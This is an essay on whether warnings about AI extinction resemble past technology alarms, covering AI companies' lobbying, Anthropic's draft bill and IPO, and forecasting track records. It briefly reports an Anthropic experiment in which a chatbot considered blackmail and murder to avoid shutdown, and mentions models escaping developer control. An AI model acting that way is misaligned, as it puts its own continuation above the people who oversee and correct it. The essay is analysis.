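The six alarms below resemble the AI case more closely, because serious people feared very large harms in all of them. But they are hand-picked, so they are more useful for showing how alarms succeed and fail than for calculating how often they do.

| Alarm | Who raised it | Evidence at the time | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Physicists who had built them | A test and two ruined cities | Deterrence, treaties, hotlines | No use in war since, but several near misses |
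| Population bomb, 1968 | Paul Ehrlich, a biologist | Population growth and food supplies | Birth control programmes, some coercive | Food supply grew faster than population |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists in the field | Reasoning about experiments not yet done | A pause, then safety rules | No known outbreak |
| Ozone depletion, 1974 | Two atmospheric chemists | Laboratory chemistry and calculation | A treaty to phase out the chemicals | Severe damage over Antarctica, now slowly healing |
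| Grey goo, 1986 | Eric Drexler, a champion of nanotechnology | Theory | Very little | Nobody has built the machines |
| Year 2000 bug, 1990s | Programmers | Tests on real software | Worldwide repairs | Minor failures |

The population bomb is the best example for critics who call concern about AI a panic. Paul Ehrlich, a scientist with a huge audience, wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did kill many people in that decade, notably in Bangladesh, but nowhere near that many, because farmers in Asia were already planting high-yielding wheat and rice. The alarm itself did harm. With plenty of foreign encouragement to reduce the birth rate, Indian officials sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure or by force.

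The biologists' fear about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, was mostly mistaken too, but it did far less harm. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with laboratory precautions that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. As evidence of safety accumulated, American authorities relaxed the rules. Human insulin from modified bacteria was on sale by 1982. The precautions were easy to loosen, and only a few hundred specialists, who mostly knew one another, had to agree to them. Such agreement is much harder to reach among AI companies spending billions of dollars to overtake one another.

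Grey goo was the idea that tiny self-copying machines could escape and consume the living world. Drexler described the danger in a 1986 book, and in 2004 he co-wrote a paper arguing that useful nanotechnology would never need machines that could escape control. The alarm faded because the technology never arrived. Grey goo was therefore a good comparison for fears about superintelligence twenty years ago, when AI could do very little, but it is a weaker one now that AI can do more.

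Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to judge. The physicists were right that other countries would get the bomb and that bombs would become far more powerful. Those who thought a nuclear war was bound to follow within a few decades were wrong, but only narrowly. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether a satellite warning of American missiles was genuine, and he guessed correctly that it wasn't. Eighty years without a nuclear war could mean that deterrence and treaties work, or that the world has been lucky.

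### The preparedness paradox

A precaution that works can look unnecessary because the harm it prevents never happens, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. The year 2000 bug is the usual example. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and could get anything that depended on dates wrong. Engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. Companies and governments spent some $300 billion or more on repairs, and when the new year arrived with few problems, many people wrongly concluded that the bug had been a hoax. In Sheffield, a program that nobody had fixed miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

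But the predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated too. Italy and Russia started their repairs late and did less, yet they had no disaster. The comparison is imperfect because they relied less on old software than the United States did and could copy other people's solutions. Still, it suggests that the bug was real and worth fixing, and that some of the money was wasted.

The evidence that precaution worked is better for ozone, because it consists of more than the absence of a disaster. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere and break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and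 two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. A NASA-led team later simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing, and found two-thirds of the ozone layer gone by 2065. Even so, by 1994 critics of regulation were listing ozone depletion as a false alarm, which is how it became one of Hansen's 88 cases.

The paradox can also be an excuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster. The 1976 swine flu campaign shows how to test such a claim. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus related to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the campaign after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome,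 a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, officials knew of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

No epidemic came. Vaccination can't explain this, because four-fifths of Americans never received the vaccine and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Hansen and Tickner still think Ford's decision was defensible given what scientists knew, so an alarm that proves false can still have been reasonable to raise.

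If frontier companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, safety advocates will say the slowdown worked, and critics who see a moral panic will say there was never any danger. Unlike the flu campaign, a worldwide slowdown would leave no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers would need to understand AI well enough to work out what would have happened without the slowdown, much as scientists could use chemistry to do this for ozone.

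### When the builders raise the alarm

Some of today's dire warnings about AI come from the companies developing it, as Transformer notes, whereas it was monks who denounced the printing press and weavers who smashed looms. Like any other warning, one from a technology's developers is evidence of danger only if they are more likely to give it when the danger is real.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 alarms about new technologies prove true, or 5%. Suppose also that the technology's own builders raised 40% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. That makes 20 true alarms from builders and 95 false ones. Learning that an alarm came from builders therefore raises the chance that it is true from 5% to about 17% (20 of 115), but most builders' alarms are still false.

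The table shows how the answer changes with two inputs: the share of all alarms that prove true, and how many times as common alarms raised by a technology's builders are among true alarms as among false ones.

| Share of all alarms that prove true | Equally common | Twice | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
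| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

The choice of reference class matters because it affects how much evidence a person needs before taking an alarm seriously. Someone who starts at 1% needs very strong evidence, while someone who starts at 50% hardly needs the builders' opinion at all. If one reasonable person used Mazur's 58% and another used the Pessimists Archive's near-zero, they would start far apart before either had thought about AI.

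The factor of four is no better established than the 5%. Mazur's finding about scientific sources suggests that expertise matters, but most of his scientists were studying a hazard, not building it. People close to the technology raised four of the six alarms above. They were right about the year 2000 bug and the power of nuclear weapons, largely wrong about recombinant DNA, and at best far too early about grey goo. Outsiders raised the other two, and were right about ozone and wrong about famine. Six cases are too few to settle whether builders judge risks better than outsiders, but these give no sign that they do so by a large margin.

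### The lifecycle of an apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, offers a subtler version of the argument from history. His April 2026 essay in Palladium, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, covers only popular predictions that technology will destroy civilisation. He finds none during the Industrial Revolution. Some British intellectuals worried in the 1860s about running out of coal, but the public took little notice. Fear that technology would destroy civilisation became popular after the First World War, when people reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Since then people have feared atomic blasts, worldwide fallout, famine, exhausted mines, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

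If this history is right, Andreessen's claim that every important technology has set off a panic does little to rebut warnings of extinction. Railways and electric light spread without any popular belief that they would end civilisation. Fears that a technology would do so began only about a century ago, and there have been perhaps ten, several of them versions of the same fear.

In Landau-Taylor's account, each of these fears develops in much the same way:

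1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two. This requires looser assumptions, which the careful ones state openly.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture and drop the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years people get tired of waiting and drift away, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

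He thinks people go wrong when they move from "possible in principle" to "soon" without justifying it. He says safety advocates have done this with AI, because the idea that intelligent machines might supplant people is old, and they mainly added the claim that such machines are close.

His list mixes dangers that were never real with real ones that people dealt with. He says the normal operation of industry solved pollution, but a few lines later he mentions that most wealthy countries made companies install pollution-control equipment. CFCs disappeared because of a treaty. He also counts Baldwin's forecast as a failure, although he estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population and around 40% in the worst-hit regions.

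The prediction of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and ruins harvests, is still disputed. Landau-Taylor points out that smoke from the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as scientists had predicted. But climate scientists estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

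Unlike the Tech Panic Cycle, which assumes that the feared disaster never comes, Landau-Taylor's lifecycle describes how beliefs spread, and he is clear that this doesn't show whether they are true. He doesn't think the technology of 2026 is especially close to destroying civilisation, but he tells readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits and to insist on an argument with no missing steps. That is good advice, and following it means no longer relying on the comparison with past alarms once better evidence is available.

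### What survival can show

Safety advocates have another reply to the argument from history. The historical record would contain no human extinction however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to record one. Suppose ten technologies in a row each had a 10% chance of killing everyone. A civilisation would survive all ten about 35% of the time. Its historians would then see ten alarms and no extinctions, just as they would if all ten technologies had been harmless.

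Survival is still some evidence that the technologies were harmless. An outsider watching the civilisation would be certain to see it survive if they were harmless, and would have a 35% chance of seeing it survive if they weren't. Survival should therefore almost triple the outsider's odds that they were harmless. Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors can reason in the same way, because they could not have observed anything but survival. Even if they can, a factor of three is modest, and it would be smaller after fewer than ten alarms.

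The reply works only for disasters that leave no witnesses. Ehrlich's predicted famines would have left many survivors to record them, and the famines did not happen. Critics who call concern about AI a panic can therefore still say that experts who predict enormous disasters are often wrong. The reply also provides no evidence that AI is dangerous, because it could be used to defend any prediction of the end of the world equally well, however implausible.

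In 2008, two men went to court to stop a new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, partly because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years, both on the Earth and on very dense stars that astronomers can still see. They didn't argue that earlier scares had come to nothing. The stars are better evidence than the Earth, because people would have been alive to notice if the stars had disappeared. Nobody has found comparable evidence that advanced AI is safe.

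## Who gains from the warnings

Critics say talk of extinction could benefit AI companies by leading to laws that keep out competitors, by making the companies' products look more powerful, or by drawing attention away from the harm those products already do. Researchers can test these causal claims by looking at what companies ask legislators for and how sales and public attention change after a warning.

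### Baptists and bootleggers

The suspicion about laws goes back to the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1976 joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls his surprise that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. He explains this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support the laws because they make more money when their legal competitors have to close.

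Marc Andreessen casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. Yandle's theory implies that the bootleggers want the law, so anyone can test Andreessen's version by checking which laws AI companies have supported. The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are insincere or wrong about drink.

AI is a field where regulatory capture could happen. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials know much less than the companies do. Legislators who want expert advice therefore have to ask the firms they mean to regulate.

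Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report 17 interviews about industry influence on AI policy with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They define capture as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence, which includes both rules that are too weak and rules that shut out newcomers. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI developers hadn't yet found a way to make money, which is now out of date. The other said legal barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, and that reason still applies.

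The interviewees also described what company lobbyists tell officials, and most of it is meant to reassure them. The lobbyists say that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, that safety hinders innovation, and that anyone who understood the engineering wouldn't be afraid. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If companies were using fear to get strict laws, they would presumably sound more frightened in those meetings.

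The 17 interviews are a small sample, and they took place in January and February 2024, before the biggest American fights over AI safety laws. A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), relies on news coverage of major AI events and found 27 patterns of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies, which are better known for opposing regulation than for asking for it.

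### What the companies lobbied for

The best evidence for the theory is the 2023 proposal by Sam Altman of OpenAI that governments license the most powerful AI. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) notes the objection that a licensing body could hand a few companies a monopoly. That June, however, TIME reported that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to make its AI Act less demanding. The company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, which would have faced strict legal duties. The French company Mistral, which had never emphasized the risk of extinction, lobbied against the same law through a co-founder who was a former minister.

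A clearer test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and could have been sued over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction risk a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes that narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed the bill.

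SB 53, a milder law that passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version when AI regulation was very unpopular. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic did get SB 1047 softened.

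Technology companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes political committees, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump, that accuse "doomers" of holding America back. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from supporters including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI rules.

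Most of these companies fought the laws that the extinction warnings were supposed to win for them. This roughly fits their history. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic is the exception, because it has often supported safety laws, which the committees say would favour it.

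Accusing others of capture can be a lobbying tactic too. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses its title as the name for this tactic, in which companies complain of capture to block rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations that serve the accuser's interests are sincere, and their examples include statements by Andreessen and Yann LeCun.

### Anthropic's draft bill

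In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a bill of its own. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would make developers of the most powerful models test them, publish the results and accept independent evaluation. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* gives the terms on which the government could stop a model:

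- The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could act on its own.

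The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Companies could pay their own auditors, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects furious reactions from safety advocates. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. Nate Soares said it would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatened everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from a Republican and a Democrat, especially in the powers it gives to write new rules and to shut down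 a model in an emergency.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that the framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The law would therefore exempt start-ups but cover Anthropic and its biggest rivals, which is not what a bootlegger seeking protection from smaller competitors would want.

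Anthropic had a different interest. In June, the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the draft would make another suspension much harder. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the company was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at a moment's notice. Bullock saw a respectable reason for such a fear, since a president who disliked a company could abuse emergency powers. Whatever its motive, Anthropic was asking for weaker enforcement than legislators had already proposed, the kind of capture most of Wei's interviewees expected.

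The clause on state laws also looks bad given the company's record. In May 2025 Anthropic was lobbying Congress to reject a federal ban on state AI rules, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, and in June 2026 it still said that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Overriding state law is not in itself a sign of capture. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published a draft that would freeze state rules on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but it would also have required audits by licensed auditors every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's draft did not require auditors to be licensed.

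Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In his statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

Warnings about AI can also give a company an advantage without any law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the largest AI companies are using safety to present themselves as the best choice for investors and chipmakers, which leaves smaller rivals short of money. He calls this "a wall or a moat" in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, notes in the same article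 that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that agency. They want to set the terms of their audits and choose the auditors, which would let them gain a reputation for caution while controlling what they must do to earn it.

### Does danger sell?

The idea that a frightening product is easier to sell became popular in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company published a small version and withheld the full one, saying people could use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of courting publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built a copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of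 computing. OpenAI published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI was looking for money when it issued the warning in February 2019, though it had no product to advertise. It set up a profit-making arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The publicity may have helped, though Microsoft was presumably also interested in a model that wrote better than any before it. Two of the people most closely involved in the decision, Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

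In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos, a model that had found serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser. It gave the model only to selected partners so they could fix their software first. Amodei says the company had models of this class in February, did not make them generally available until June, and probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. That estimate is his own, and exclusivity can also make a product more desirable. But Anthropic's revenue had already risen from an annual rate of $9 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion by the week of the announcement, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #163*. People outside the company had little reason to fear Mythos before then, so fear of it can't explain that growth.

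The partners could also check whether the flaws were real. A later version, Mythos 5.1, was harder to check. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions a report that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get to examine it before its release. The article appeared in September, when critics were calling the industry's warnings "marketing hype" ahead of its share sales.

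Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a record, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In its filing, the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses the company of warning the public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while boasting about it to investors. An AI that speeds up its own development could be both profitable and dangerous, so the two messages are consistent, and Tegmark's complaint is about the company's conduct.

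None of this shows that the warnings raised the price. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT could have caused the surge in both investment and fear. To separate the effect of warnings from that of the progress that prompts them, researchers could give professional investors the same description of a model, but show only half of them a warning from its maker. If the warning made investors willing to pay more, that would suggest that warnings can raise a company's price. Now that Anthropic's shares are traded, economists could also measure how their price moves after a warning compared with the rest of the market, though they would have to exclude days when the company also announced a new model. Internal messages that discussed fear as a sales technique would be better evidence of motive than either study, and lawsuits sometimes reveal such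 messages.

One YouTube film offers a small piece of evidence that danger attracts viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made the film about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper. The film was the same, so the new title probably made much of the difference. However, it attracted viewers rather than customers or investors.

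The claim that warnings drew founders and money into AI has much better support, because it doesn't depend on timing alone. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) traces the personal connections. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to safety advocacy, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many in the field in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

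This is good evidence that the warnings influenced who founded these companies. It is harder to know whether AI would have advanced more slowly without them. Google and Facebook were already investing heavily in neural networks, and Google researchers invented the Transformer. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013 whether publicity about the danger might speed AI up. Both agreed that it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. So the companies could have gained a great deal from people who did not want to help them.

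### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about enormous future harms, which make discrimination and deepfakes look minor. The tobacco industry, by contrast, used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that the September warnings had pushed aside existing dangers, such as military systems that help to kill people.

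Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary readers from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

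The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
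| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and mostly no less worried about AI's present harms. The exception was the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment found no such fall, and its results make one of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group in June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

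That is fairly strong evidence that readers aren't distracted, at least for a few minutes after seeing five headlines. It can't show what happens in a legislature or a newsroom. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a committee has limited hours for hearings and a newspaper has one front page, so a new subject takes time or space from another. Officials also hear from lobbyists and donors for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or to regulators' attention.

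There is little evidence about institutions. IT Brew cites an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, which found that coverage of AI gave existential risk disproportionate attention compared with issues such as inequality. But the number of articles about a subject can rise even as its share of coverage falls. American states considered about 600 AI bills in 2024, the year after the statement on extinction, and passed about 100. Many of those laws dealt with deepfakes and other present harms, so concern about extinction did not prevent them, although more might have passed without it.

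Kayser-Bril's main example is the EU. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules, and he says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. But the Act became stricter for frontier companies in that period. The Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, while the law passed in 2024 did, with extra duties for the most capable models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, citing simplicity and competitiveness. Extinction talk may have changed which rules the EU cared about most, but it doesn't seem to have saved the companies from regulation.

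A proper test of the claim would count the hearings, bills, enforcement staff and news articles devoted to present harms before and after the warnings of May 2023 and September 2026. Safety advocates make a similar complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the companies' sudden talk of caution was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act against extinction.

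### Who pays the advocates

Some advocacy money now goes to people who make videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce material about AI safety and, according to the application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. Videos on the British group ControlAI's own channel drew a little over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, but the group has reached far more people by paying established creators. One such collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. Creators at a programme in Berkeley agreed that, for eight weeks, 60% of their output would be about AI's effects on society.

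Viewers should know when someone has paid for a video, just as they should know who paid for a political advertisement. But the money seems to buy attention more than belief. Hank Green, whose *SciShow* ran the sponsored episode, said in a statement that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The sums are also small compared with the industry's. At $100,000 a month, the institute's programme would take more than 80 years to spend what Leading the Future started with, although the institute has far more money than the programme uses.

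The donors have a more serious conflict of interest. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. *Follow the Power*, amuseonx's partisan attack on the publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation, lists the grants to advocacy groups that a fund associated with Tallinn recommended in 2025. They include $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Staff from both groups were among the first to share Coxon's post. The groups these donors fund campaign for AI laws, and if the donors still hold their Anthropic shares, they would profit from any law that helped the company.

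But Calvin, who works for one of these groups, led the criticism of Anthropic's draft bill. If the donors were using the groups to help Anthropic, the groups should at least have gone easy on it. Kokotajlo does worry that many safety advocates are "too cozy" with AI companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. That reluctance describes the danger better than a secret plan does, and it would be hard to detect because its main effect would be that some proposals were never made.

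### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but "races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November.

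Many prominent safety advocates signed, including Soares, Tegmark, Roman Yampolskiy and the leaders of several groups that want a pause. People who agree with them about little else also signed. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and Émile Torres attacks the ideology behind both the race to build advanced AI and the fear of it. Gary Marcus signed too, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer a survey because he thought it assumed the "AI-doomer" view.

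The central complaint is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf thinks the company was giving up a "veneer of safety" it had used as marketing, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. If so, it did this while its revenue was growing faster than ever, which suggests that customers cared more about how well Claude worked than about that marketing.

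Amodei had answered much of this weeks earlier in his reply to Calvin. He said a company must be at the frontier to influence the others, admitted some mistakes, and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and blocking so many biology questions that biologists joke about it. The statement doesn't account for those costs. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also notes that the statement judges the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

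Some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. But most signatories are academics, writers and campaigners with no obvious stake in a rival AI company.

The statement is strong evidence that leading safety advocates are not working for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against Yandle's theory, in which Baptists can denounce bootleggers and still support a law that makes the bootleggers rich. The theory's relevance here depends on whether Anthropic would profit from the laws its critics want. Several of them want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which would be very bad for a company that investors have just valued at $1.5 trillion, largely because they expect it to build much more powerful AI.

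## Whose predictions have held up

In recent years, people who predicted slow progress in AI have mostly been wrong, and people who predicted disasters by specific dates have not done much better. Both sides tend to remember their successes, so the most useful predictions are those with a date and a result that an outsider could check.

### What language models supposedly could not do

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering that question correctly. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He has since said he meant particular problems, such as unreliability and invented facts, which models still have. But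 few people who believed the title would have expected how much models improved over the next four years.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his exams, marked it a D, and bet in January 2023 that no AI would get A's on nearly all of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March.

Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for a set of competition mathematics problems, of which the best model could then solve about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and AI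 has since proved new theorems.

Marcus has done better at predicting what companies would sell. In March 2024 he expected that year to bring no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, several rival models about as good as GPT-4, a price war, and no solution to models making up facts. He was roughly right on all of these, although OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which led to much of the later progress, also appeared that year.

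Some sceptical forecasts are still open. In 2022 Marcus listed five tasks and predicted that AI would manage fewer than three of them by the end of 2029. The tasks include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which remains hard for AI, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, which AI now does. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years.

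Sceptics can also say, with some justification, that the systems of 2026 are not plain language models. Developers have trained them on problems with checkable answers and given them tools, and Marcus had long argued for combining neural networks with other methods. But developers made these additions quickly and progress did not stall, which matters more for judging how much time is left.

### What safety advocates expected

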